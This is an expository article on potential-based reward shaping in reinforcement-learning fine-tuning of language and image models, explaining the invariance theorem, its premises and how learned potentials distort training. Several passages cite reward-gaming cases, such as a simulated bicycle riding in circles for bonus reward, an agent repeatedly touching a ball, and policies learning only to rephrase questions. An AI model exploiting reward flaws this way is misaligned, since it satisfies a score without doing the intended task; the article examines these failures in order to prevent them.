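# Dense rewards from learned potentials: when they preserve the intended objective and when they distort it

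## Why fine-tuning uses dense credit, and which objectives are at stake

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and making the actions that preceded high scores more likely. Developers of text and image generators use it to fine-tune models that have already learned to produce fluent text or plausible pictures by imitating many examples. This fine-tuning pushes the model towards outputs that score well, such as correct solutions, answers people prefer, or pictures that match their captions. The score usually comes once, at the end. Dense credit is reward, or a similar signal, for individual steps along the way, such as a word, a line of a proof, or one stage in removing noise from a picture.

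Dense credit can speed up learning, but it can also change what the model learns to do. For one way of adding it, potential-based shaping, a 1999 theorem rules out such a change under stated conditions. The extra reward for each step is the change in a number assigned to the current state, called the potential. Early work used hand-written potentials, but in fine-tuning the potential is now often the output of another neural network, which is sometimes wrong. Whether the theorem's guarantee still holds then depends on how the step rewards enter training, and whether the guarantee is useful depends on what the final score measures.

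### Text and images as decision processes

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward for each step. The policy gives a probability to every action in every state, and in fine-tuning the policy is the model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the usual version for language models, in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The next state is the same text with that token added, so the transition is deterministic. A designer can also treat a whole reasoning step as one action, which cuts an episode from thousands of actions to perhaps a dozen.

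This set-up makes states hard to score. Pan and colleagues point out that the number of states grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token texts. A learned scorer's training data includes almost none of them, and as fine-tuning changes the policy, the scorer is applied to texts further and further from that data.

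State transitions also stop being deterministic once the model uses tools, because the web page or program it interacts with supplies part of the next state. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, treats each complete response as one action in this setting.

Image generation by diffusion has the same structure. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it gradually over tens of steps. The state is the prompt, the timestep and the current noisy image. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image, which the model draws from a bell-shaped distribution around its own prediction. This randomness gives the action a probability that training can raise or lower. The current state and action fully determine the next state, and the reward normally comes when the image is finished. The designer fixes the number of steps in advance,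 whereas a language model can create more opportunities for step rewards by lengthening its answer.

### How a policy learns from reward

To introduce the vocabulary with a toy example, suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?" and a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Half the time, the model starts by splitting the product into 10 × 6 and 7 × 6, and then has an 80% chance of finishing correctly. Otherwise it guesses outright, with a 20% chance of being correct.

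The return is the sum of rewards over the whole episode, which here is 1 or 0. The reward-to-go is the sum from a given step to the end. When the only reward comes at the end, the two are equal at every step. If the checker also gave 0.2 for splitting, a correct episode that began with a split would have a return of 1.2 and a reward-to-go of 1 after the split. A discount factor γ below 1 would shrink later rewards, but fine-tuning of language models commonly sets γ to 1.

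The value function is the expected reward-to-go from a state under a particular policy. At the prompt it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. After the split it is 0.8, and after the guess it is 0.2. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average from the same state, so splitting has an advantage of +0.3 and guessing has an advantage of −0.3. The advantages at a state always average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*).

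A policy-gradient method turns these quantities into changes in the network. It samples episodes and moves the parameters in the direction

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ],

where J is the expected return, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of the action taken, Gₜ is the reward-to-go and b is a baseline. A baseline is any quantity that does not depend on the action. Subtracting it leaves the expected gradient alone, because the probabilities of all actions sum to one and the average of ∇ log π is therefore zero. It does reduce noise. In the toy case, let the policy have one adjustable number, the log-odds of splitting. The expected gradient is 0.15 whether b is 0 or 0.5, but the variance of an estimate from one episode falls from about 0.10 to 0.04. The value function is a natural choice of baseline, and Gₜ − V(sₜ) is then a noisy estimate of the advantage.

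Many training runs also penalise the policy for drifting away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began. The penalty for an action is a coefficient β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. If training has raised the probability of splitting from 0.5 to 0.9 and β is 0.1, the penalty for each split is 0.1 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.06. This is meant to keep the model from producing strange outputs that happen to score well. The penalty applies to every token, but it is not dense credit, because it is part of the stated training objective and carries no information about which token earned the final score.

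### Reward models and the trouble with one final score

A rule can check the answer to 17 × 6 but not whether a summary is helpful, so developers train a second network to imitate human judgement. One kind, the outcome reward model, scores a finished output. It may be trained on outputs labelled right or wrong, or on pairs of outputs labelled with the one people preferred. With pairs, the usual method fits the scores so that the difference between them predicts which output people will prefer. An output that scores one point higher than the other has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred.

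A process reward model (PRM) scores each intermediate step of reasoning, so it needs many more labels than a model that scores only the final answer. People can mark each step as sound or faulty, or a program can restart the language model from a given step several times and record how often it reaches the right answer. The first method measures whether the step is sound, while the second estimates how likely the language model is to succeed from there.

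The argument for scoring individual steps starts with credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions were responsible for a result. In Randløv's (1998) Danish article *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle turns the handlebars slightly back and forth and is punished when the bicycle falls over. Some of those turns caused the fall and others may have delayed it, but the punishment is a single number that doesn't distinguish between them. With only that signal, the program needed about 500 falls on average before it could keep its balance.

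Language models face a much longer version of this problem. Zhang estimates that a typical solution takes around 500 tokens for school-level word problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. In one reported software-engineering set-up, an episode averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so GRPO penalizes every token of a sound derivation that has an arithmetic slip on the last line. Zhang calls this crude but grants that it works for shorter episodes.

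Averaged over enough samples, uniform credit still favors good steps, because they appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, but the estimate is noisy. The alternative is to estimate credit closer to the action. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) separates the choice of how finely to divide the credit from the choice of how far back along the sequence to carry each reward. The parameter λ controls that distance, from the immediate step at 0 to the full reward-to-go at 1. Most methods for language models set λ to 1 and carry the final reward all the way back.

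There is decent evidence that dividing credit more finely helps. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) compares two methods for responses that earn several rewards at once, such as one for correct content and one for correct formatting tags. Both methods compute identical advantages for each reward and differ only in which tokens receive them. Placing each advantage on the relevant tokens, rather than spreading it uniformly, gave the best average on all three tasks and all six models. The comparison is unusually well controlled, but uniform spreading has an extra disadvantage when there are several rewards, because most of the credit on any token then comes from rewards unrelated to it.

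In the toy case, the value rose from 0.5 to 0.8 when the model chose to split, and the difference of 0.3 is exactly the advantage of splitting. When transitions are deterministic, there is no discounting, and no reward comes before the end, the advantage of a step always equals the change in value it causes. Someone who knew the value function could therefore calculate the credit for every step. But nobody knows it for a model of any substantial size, and direct checks on intermediate steps are scarce. Of 42 papers on credit assignment coded in full for Zhang's survey, which are not a random sample of the field, 32 propose a mechanism meant to cope with that scarcity. An obvious substitute for the value function is a network trained to estimate how promising a partial answer is.

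### Three objectives and two gaps

Adding such a network means that a training run involves three objectives, and discussions of dense credit often merge them.

The intended objective is what the designers want the model to do. For a mathematics model, this might be sound reasoning that a reader can follow to a correct answer. No reward signal captures it perfectly. The second objective is the base reward, which training is officially meant to maximise. It might reward a match between the final answer and the answer key, and it includes the penalty for drift if there is one. The third objective is the base reward plus dense credit, which the training algorithm actually optimises.

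There is a specification gap between the intended objective and the base reward. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observes that much research never encounters this gap because established benchmarks come with reward functions already written, while in a real application the choice of reward can decide whether a project succeeds. Murphy illustrates the gap with Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that is told to make as many paper clips as possible and turns the world into a factory. A milder case is common in language models, which can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning and still receive full reward when graded against an answer key.

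The credit gap lies between the base reward and the base reward plus dense credit. Murphy's example is a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for contact with the ball and learns to touch it, release it and touch it again. The base reward for winning the match is sound, but the bonus makes repeated touching earn more reward. Process scores can open the same gap if a designer simply adds them up, because ten steps at 0.9 each then total twice as much as five, whatever the final answer.

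Closing one gap does not close the other. Dense credit that perfectly preserves the base reward also preserves its flaws, and may lead the model to them sooner. According to Pan and colleagues, process reward models were motivated partly by the fact that correct answers can rest on bad reasoning. A designer who adds step scores for that reason wants to change which policy is best, so a guarantee that dense credit leaves the best policy unchanged would defeat the purpose. The guarantee is attractive only to a designer who trusts the base reward and wants the model to learn it faster, so it helps to know which aim a method's designers had.

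### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known example of the credit gap comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which a simulated bicycle had to stay upright and ride to a goal. A bicycle rarely reaches a distant goal by accident, so the first experiments added a reward for driving towards it, with no penalty for driving away. The bicycle circled near its starting point with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to the passage quoted in *Policy invariant explicit shaping* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021). It earned reward on the half of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

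Circling was a good policy for the reward the agent was given, so learning had not failed. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the case to a short track on which each move loses 1 point, except the last move, into the goal, which earns 100. Suppose each forward move except the last gets 3 extra points. It then earns 2, while a backward move still loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1. Riding straight to the goal from the far end of the track earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106 points. Going back and forth earns more than that after 107 rounds and, without discounting, has no upper limit.

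A penalty of the right size for moving backward fixes the example. Klassen gives the positions along the track potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, with 9 at the goal as well, and adds to each move's reward the potential after it minus the potential before it. Forward moves still earn 2 points, but backward moves now lose 4, so a round trip loses 2 points, as it did before shaping. Every route from the far end to the goal gains the same 9 points from shaping, whatever its length, so the bonus cannot favour one route over another.

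For a bicycle on a line, we could have found that penalty by trial and error. The right penalty for "going backwards" is much less obvious in a task with thousands of states and many routes between them. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces well-known failures of this kind to extra rewards that do not come from a potential, and proves that adding rewards that do come from a potential leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

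## What the invariance theorem proves

In symbols, potential-based shaping adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the base reward for each step from a state s to the next state s′, where Φ is the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a policy is optimal in the shaped version of a task exactly when it is optimal in the original. Nothing in the proof requires Φ to describe the task well. A designer could pick its values by rolling dice.

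### The intermediate scores cancel

Take an episode of three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Discounting multiplies the reward of the second step by γ and that of the third by γ², so the shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The agent gains the potential of s₁ when it arrives there and loses it when it leaves, and the discount makes the two amounts equal, so they cancel. The same happens at s₂. Over an episode of T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. Similarly, the total climb minus the total descent on a walk depends only on where the walk starts and ends.

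In text generation, the prompt fixes the starting state before the policy acts. If the designer sets the potential of every finished answer to zero, each episode's return changes by −Φ(s₀), and so does the expected return of every policy. Over a set of training prompts, the change is the average of −Φ(s₀), which is still the same for all policies. The result also holds for tasks that never end if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, because γᵀΦ(s_T) then shrinks to zero. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that the argument holds for any transition probabilities. It therefore covers a model that uses tools, even though nobody can predict exactly what a web page will return.

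Subtracting the same constant from every return preserves the optimal policy, the ranking of all policies, and the difference in return between any two. A policy that falls 0.02 short of the best with shaping also falls 0.02 short without it. This is useful in practice because a neural network cannot represent every possible policy, and the best one it can represent is the same with or without shaping.

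The cancellation also removes the incentive to ride in circles, but a common explanation of this is wrong, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can earn shaping reward by looping. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is −10 everywhere except at the end, where it is 0. Each step around a loop then gives a shaping reward of −9 + 10 = 1, and the final step gives 10. An agent that finishes at once gets 10. One that first takes k steps around the loop gets, after discounting, 10(1 − 0.9ᵏ) from looping and 10 × 0.9ᵏ from finishing, which also add up to 10. Looping gives the agent part of this total earlier but does not increase it.

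### Action values and the penalty for drift

The same addition works from the middle of an episode. From a state s onwards, the shaping rewards come to −Φ(s) whichever action the agent takes next. Let Q(s, a), the action value, be the expected reward-to-go after taking action a in state s. Its shaped counterpart is

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Klassen derives this for the optimal policy from the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and regrouping turns the equation for the original task into the equation for the shaped one. The identity also holds for every other policy. Because shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every action in a state, the actions' advantages do not change. In the 17 × 6 example, a potential of 5 at the prompt lowers the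 value of splitting from 0.8 to −4.2 and the value of guessing from 0.2 to −4.8, so splitting is still ahead by 0.6.

When training includes the penalty for drifting from a reference model, the best policy no longer puts all its probability on the best action. It weighs each action's value against the cost of moving away from the reference:

π*(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β),

where Q now includes the expected penalties of later steps. Shaping multiplies every weight in a state by exp(−Φ(s)/β). This common factor disappears when we divide the weights by their sum to get probabilities. In the multiplication example, suppose that the reference model splits half the time, that β is 0.5 and that the later steps stay as they are. The best policy then splits with a probability of 76.9%, whatever the potential of the prompt.

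*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves the theorem for training with a penalty of this kind. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the matching result for the closely related case where training rewards a policy for staying random. The drift penalty therefore doesn't prevent us from using the theorem for language models.

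### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. They write in their abstract that any other transformation, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant, "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the task. For any added reward that lacks the potential form, there is some combination of transitions and base reward in which it makes a worse policy optimal. The added reward may still be harmless in a particular task. For example, a bonus of 0.01 for splitting the product would not change which first step is best, because splitting was already ahead by 0.6.

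Bahrpeyma argues against reading the converse as proof that every useful bonus must be potential-based, as people sometimes do. With more assumptions about the task or the bonus, other constructions also preserve the optimum. Generalized Reward Matching, for example, lets a bonus depend on the whole history of an episode, provided that later steps subtract all of it before the episode ends.

Bonuses without any such structure are less certain to preserve the intended objective. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write reward functions for grid puzzles with keys and doors, and they state that these functions carry no invariance guarantee. A bonus that the agent can collect only once, such as one for picking up a key, avoids the problem in the bicycle example, where the agent could collect the bonus endlessly, but it can still change which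 of two routes the agent prefers.

A drift penalty makes the converse much stricter. Without the penalty, a bonus changes the optimal policy only if it is large enough to reverse the ranking of two actions, but with it, the optimal policy assigns exact probabilities to actions, which shift whenever the actions' relative values change. The bonus of 0.01 for splitting moves the optimal probability from 76.9% to 77.2%. *Utilizing Prior Solutions* therefore proves necessity for each individual task, whereas the 1999 result had to consider all tasks. If two rewards share an optimal policy, every action has the same advantage under both. The difference between the rewards, averaged over next states, is then γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the difference between their optimal value functions. Both value functions are zero once the episode is over, so the final potential is also zero.

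This last condition is important for text because a partial answer contains its own history, so there is only one way to reach it. Without discounting, any scheme of step bonuses is then a potential difference, because we can define Φ as the running total of the bonuses so far. Even the sum of process scores that favoured longer answers has this form, with a potential of 9 after ten steps at 0.9 each. Since every such scheme has this form, only the requirement that all finished answers have the same potential rules any of them out.

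### A badly wrong potential

Suppose a checker for "What is 17 × 6?" gives a reward of 1 for the exact answer, 0.4 for an estimate within 5 of it and 0 for anything else. A learned scorer assigns a potential to the answer after each line, but its ratings are almost the reverse of what they should be. It assigns a potential of 2 to the prompt, a low potential to a sound derivation and a high potential to one that is about to go wrong. Finished answers have a potential of zero, and γ is 1.

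| Answer, line by line | Base reward | Φ after line 1 | Φ after line 2 | Shaping reward for each line | Total shaping | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 6 + 7 × 6; 60 + 42; 102 | 1 | −5 | −10 | −7, −5, +10 | −2 | −1 |
| a bit more than 17 × 5; 85 and some; about 100 | 0.4 | 3 | 1 | +1, −2, −1 | −2 | −1.6 |
| 20 × 6 − 3 × 6; 120 − 18; 112 | 0 | 8 | 20 | +6, +12, −20 | −2 | −2 |

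The correct answer still ranks first, the estimate second and the wrong answer last, with the same gaps of 0.6 and 0.4. The wrong answer gains 18 points over its first two lines and loses 20 on the third. If the scores were a thousand times worse, that loss would be larger, but the ranking and the gaps would stay the same.

The invariance theorem provides the strongest argument that errors in a learned potential do no harm. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) make this argument in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* for agents that a language model guides through a task. The language model rates progress towards the current subgoal from 0 to 1, and Φ is a multiple of this rating. The paper concludes that the ratings can be wrong at any state without changing the set of optimal policies. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) reaches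 the same conclusion for potentials learned from a vision language model, provided that final states have zero potential.

Hounwanou and colleagues also checked the result numerically on a task with three states and a discount of 0.9. The same policy was best under all four potentials they tried, including one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the base reward. The check is not very demanding, since only one of the four possible policies ever reaches the goal. It also doesn't follow the rule that the final potential must be zero. With a potential of 1 everywhere, including the end, the best return fell from 0.90 to 0.71. If the final potential had been zero, it would have fallen to −0.10. The algebraic proof, which depends on its premises, is much better evidence than this experiment.

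### The premises

To conclude that a learned potential leaves the trained model aimed at the intended objective, we need all of the following.

1. The added reward is exactly γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ depends only on the state and γ is the discount used in training. Leaving γ out of the formula while training with a discount adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to every step, which pays the agent for lingering in high-scoring states. A signal that merely resembles a potential difference does not qualify either. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which trains models to write machine-checkable proofs, uses a value-based potential only as a picture of what good step credit should look like, and attaches no formal guarantee to it.

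2. The endpoints favour no policy. The policy has no influence on the starting state, and the final potential is zero or contributes the same discounted amount to every episode. Yang (2026), in *PhysEDA*, derives the telescoped sum correctly for a program that places capacitors on a chip, but gives finished layouts different potentials, so the sum still depends on what the program does.

3. Training credits each action with the full reward-to-go. In the table, the first line of the wrong answer earns 6 points at once, while the first line of the correct answer loses 7. A learner that looked only at the immediate reward would choose the wrong one, because the repayment comes later.

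4. Nothing rescales the rewards after shaping. Clipping the −20 in the table to −1, for instance, would let the wrong answer keep most of its 18 points. With a drift penalty, even multiplying all rewards by the same number changes the optimum. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that a factor above 1 tends to make the best policy less random and a factor below 1 more so.

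5. The base reward stays in the sum, and it is correct. If the shaping rewards replaced it, every policy would have the same return, −Φ(s₀), and there would be nothing to learn. Invariance requires only that the base reward stays. Its correctness matters for the further step from the base reward to what the designers intended.

6. Training reaches an optimum. The theorem compares policies and leaves open how quickly, or by what route, a learning algorithm moves from one to another.

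### Effects on learning speed

A fine-tuning run stops when its budget runs out, whether or not the policy is optimal by then. Two potentials can therefore produce different models even if they preserve the same optimal policy.

Shaping makes learning very easy if Φ is the optimal value function, because the shaped value of every state is then zero. The best action in each state has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. Ng and colleagues tried to approximate the optimal value function in a grid world where moves succeeded 80% of the time. According to Klassen, they used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential.

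Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, explain the gain through the "reward horizon", the number of decisions between an action and a reward that gives the agent information about that action. When shaping makes this horizon short, the agent can concentrate on a small critical region of the task, and learning time grows polynomially with the size of that region instead of depending on the size of the whole task.

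What happens with a poor potential is clearest in Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated action values and corrects one entry after each step. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. For the shaped learner, the correction after a step is proportional to

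r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a).

The unshaped learner's entries are larger by Φ, so its correction contains the same terms. Given the same experience, the two tables change by the same amounts, so they continue to differ by exactly Φ(s). If the learners choose actions by comparing the entries within a state, as nearly all do, they also behave identically.

Shaping is therefore a first guess at the values, which experience gradually overwrites. In the table of answers, the scorer gave the wrong derivation a potential of 20 after its second line. With a learning rate of 0.1, a learner starting from that guess would need to write the wrong last line about 50 times before its estimate came within 0.1 of the true value. A learner is drawn to overrated states and corrects their values by visiting them, but it may hardly ever visit underrated ones. Wiewiora warns that when the initial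 values are too low, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, whereas it grows only polynomially when they are too high and transitions are deterministic.

Wiewiora proves the equivalence for tabular Q-learning and extends it to related algorithms. In a neural network, however, a correction at one state also changes the estimates at others. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming the equivalence holds for neural networks, or for agents whose choices depend on the absolute level of the values. The equivalence also fails when the potential changes during training. A language model could not visit every partial answer 50 times, so it can correct a bad guess only by generalising.

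Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, showed how sensitive learning can be to a change that is irrelevant under the theorem. They added the same number to every potential except the final ones. This preserves the optimal policy and the preferences between non-final states, but changes the individual rewards. With γ at 0.95, lowering the non-final potentials by 20 adds 1 to the reward for every ordinary step and 20 to the reward for the last step.

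In their grid world, an agent had to walk from one corner to the opposite one, and the potential was based on the exact distance to the goal. When the only reward was for reaching the goal, the agent found the optimal route within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched its initial value estimates. With the other shifts, it did not improve at all in that time. Even with the optimal value function as the potential, agents on a 25-by-25 grid failed to converge within 100,000 steps when their initial estimates were all 1 or all −1.

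When the base reward instead subtracted 1 point per step, some runs with the recommended shift learned quickly and others never learned. In the failed runs, the large reward for the last step drew the agent back to places where the time limit had once ended an episode.

The effect carried over to small neural networks. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, shifts that added a positive amount to each step's reward left performance near zero, while shifts that added zero or a negative amount beat training without shaping. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley and loses 1 point per step, only the settings that added 0 or 1 per step solved the task reliably, and 1 worked best. These are toy problems with five or ten runs per setting, and the methods usually used to fine-tune language models do not choose actions from a table of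 values. The results still show that shaping can harm a real training run even when it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) also reports a 2025 finding that using an agent's own value estimates as the potential helped in some environments and made learning worse in others.

Policy-gradient methods are closer to language-model practice, and there we can calculate the cost of a bad potential. With the full reward-to-go and a final potential of zero, shaping replaces Gₜ with Gₜ − Φ(sₜ), so the potential acts as a baseline. The expected gradient is the same at every point in training, which is a stronger property than sharing an optimum. The noise can be very different. In the 17 × 6 example, with no other baseline, the variance of the gradient estimate from one episode is

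0.04 + 0.25(Φ − 0.5)²,

where Φ is the potential of the prompt and 0.5 is its true value. This gives 0.10 without shaping, 5.1 for a potential of 5 and 95 for a potential of 20. To estimate the gradient as precisely as without shaping, a trainer would need about 50 times as many episodes in the second case and more than 900 times as many in the third. GRPO's subtraction of the group average would remove this particular error, but not so easily errors that differ from one partial answer to another.

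Yang worries that shaping that is too strong can overwhelm the base reward early in training, and multiplies the shaping by a weight that falls from 1 to 0 over 200 rounds. Hounwanou and colleagues write more generally that "a bad Φ can slow learning arbitrarily" and, in the extreme, steer exploration away from the productive parts of the task. They leave open whether an actual language model's ratings speed up learning or slow it down. Querying their 14-billion-parameter model at every step would have stretched training to weeks on their hardware, so they ran their pilot with the shaping switched off.

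## What learned potentials measure and how they go wrong

Any function of the state can serve as a potential, but how much a learned potential helps depends on what it estimates. Designers now use reward models' scores for unfinished text, a helper model's success rate, the probability a model assigns to the right answer, and ratings or rankings given by language and vision-language models. These scores estimate different things, so a score that is accurate for one purpose can mislead for another.

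### Correct steps and promising steps

Suppose a model starts on 17 × 6 by writing "17 × 6 is the same as 6 × 17". The line is correct but doesn't help. If the model had a 50% chance of reaching the right answer before writing it, it still has about a 50% chance afterwards. A scorer that checks whether each step is correct gives the line full marks, while one that estimates the chance of success records no progress.

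*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses "process reward model" to mean a scorer of correctness, and notes that other papers use it for scorers of eventual success. The training labels for a correctness scorer mark the first faulty step, because it is unclear what "correct" means after a mistake. A perfect correctness score, used as a potential, would be 1 until the first error and 0 from then on. Every correct step would earn 0 and the first error −1, so the useful split into 10 × 6 and 7 × 6 would earn no more than the restatement. If the potential is the chance of success, the split earns 0.3 and the restatement 0. That potential also falls only slightly after a faulty line that the model will probably correct.

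*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) trains one output to predict whether each step is correct and another to predict the chance of success. A second language model labels each step as correct or faulty, and the labels for the chance of success come from sampled continuations or final outcomes.

Correct but useless steps also occur in machine-checked proofs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* scores each proof command by whether the proof checker Lean accepts it. In one failed attempt at an olympiad problem about an unknown function, the model plugged nine pairs of numbers into the given equation and simplified the results, all without an error. It then called an automatic procedure for linear integer arithmetic, which cannot handle an unknown function. The whole approach was unproductive, but only the last command was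 penalized for an error.

### A chance of success belongs to one policy

The simplest learned potential is an outcome reward model applied to unfinished text. If developers trained it only on finished answers, its training did not determine how it should score partial ones, and a good answer may score badly just because it is incomplete. Image reward models have the same problem with partly denoised images.

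Developers can instead label every partial answer with the outcome of the full one. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) warns that outcome-based scores tend to be too pessimistic about intermediate steps, because a later error hides that earlier ones were right. This is a flaw if the score should measure correctness, but the low score may accurately estimate how often the model that wrote the training answers goes on to succeed.

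Restarting a model from each step and checking its answers gives a more direct estimate. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two ways of turning these trials into labels. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and the hard label is 1 if at least one of them does. After the outright guess in the multiplication example, the model succeeds 20% of the time, so the soft label averages 0.2, but with eight continuations the hard label is 1 in 83% of cases. A scorer trained on hard labels therefore estimates whether the model would succeed at least once in eight tries.

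Both labels depend on the model that writes the continuations. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a scorer trained on them estimates only that model's potential to reach the right answer, which can be a poor guide to whether the step is correct. For example, a weak model may fail to reach the right answer even after a correct step.

The estimate also goes out of date. In the multiplication example, the value of the prompt is 0.5 because the policy splits the product half the time. If training raises this to 90%, the value becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and a scorer frozen at the start is 0.24 too low. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes outcome reward models from value functions by how they are trained, since both can share the same architecture. Developers train an outcome reward model once, on fixed labels, but keep training a value function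 on the current policy's outputs. A frozen scorer is still a valid potential, but it becomes a worse baseline as the policy improves.

### Progress under a helper policy

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue for estimating success under a separate policy, which they call the prover, rather than under the policy being trained. Their reward for a reasoning step is the change in the prover's chance of success.

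Setlur and colleagues give two reasons not to use the policy's own advantages as a dense reward. Policy-gradient training with the outcome reward already pushes in the direction of those advantages, so adding them again brings no new information. And on hard problems a weak policy almost always fails, so its chance of success barely changes from one step to the next. A very strong prover, however, succeeds even after a step that only restates the question, so its chance of success doesn't distinguish that step from a useful one. When Setlur and colleagues used a strong prover's chance of success as the reward, instead of the change in it, they got policies that only rephrased the question.

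A useful prover has intermediate strength. One way to build one is to let the base policy try K times and keep the best answer, which raises the chance of success from Q to 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ. Suppose the base policy succeeds 5% of the time after one step and 1% after another, a gap of 4 percentage points. With K = 32, the chances are 81% and 28%, a gap of 53 points. With K = 1,000, both are nearly 100%, so the gap nearly disappears. In a toy task where the policy had to produce a hidden sequence of numbers, Setlur and colleagues found that only provers of intermediate strength helped.

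When models with 2 and 9 billion parameters were trained on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, adding progress rewards gave test accuracy more than 7% higher than outcome rewards alone and required about a sixth of the samples. Earlier automated process rewards had improved accuracy by only 1–2%. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for training policies of both sizes, although those policies outperformed it within a few updates. A potential can evidently be useful without being a good estimate of the current policy's value.

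Setlur and colleagues present progress as a difference in potential, but their training rule drops one of the theorem's premises. It credits each step with the outcome plus α times that step's own progress, leaving out the progress of later steps. If later progress counted, the differences would telescope to the final outcome minus the prover's chance of success before the step, and the prover would supply only a baseline and a larger weight on the outcome. Because later progress is left out, the prover's estimates for individual steps influence training and can distort it. If the prover does better after one step but the policy does better after another, a large enough α ranks the prover's better step higher. The theoretical analysis in *Rewarding Progress* therefore requires that the prover and the policy not disagree too much.

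### The likelihood of the right answer

Sampling many continuations is expensive. When the right answer is known, a cheaper potential is the probability that a model assigns to it, given the text so far. Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, use this for language models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. In each of up to four turns, the model reasons, sends a query and reads three passages. A teacher model then computes the potential

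Φ(S) = log Σ p(A | S),

where S is the text so far and the sum runs over all accepted answers A. The turn earns α times the change in Φ. If a search raises the probability of the right answer from 2% to 10%, Φ rises by about 1.6, and with α at 0.1 the turn earns 0.16. A correct final answer earns 1. The teacher is a frozen copy of the policy, which the training program replaces with a newer copy every so often.

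This potential measures how likely the teacher would be to answer correctly now, rather than after more searches. When a question needs two facts in sequence, the first search may be necessary but barely raise this probability.

Xie and colleagues trained models on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, then tested them on those two datasets and five others. They mainly compare their method with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that uses a learned value function as its baseline, trained here with only the final reward. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched an accepted answer, for models with 7 and 3 billion parameters.

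| Benchmark | PPO, 7B | TIPS, 7B | PPO, 3B | TIPS, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 42.0 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 43.5 |
| TriviaQA | 63.7 | 64.3 | 58.3 | 58.8 |
| PopQA | 43.6 | 44.5 | 42.8 | 42.8 |
| HotpotQA | 34.5 | 43.0 | 27.1 | 31.4 |
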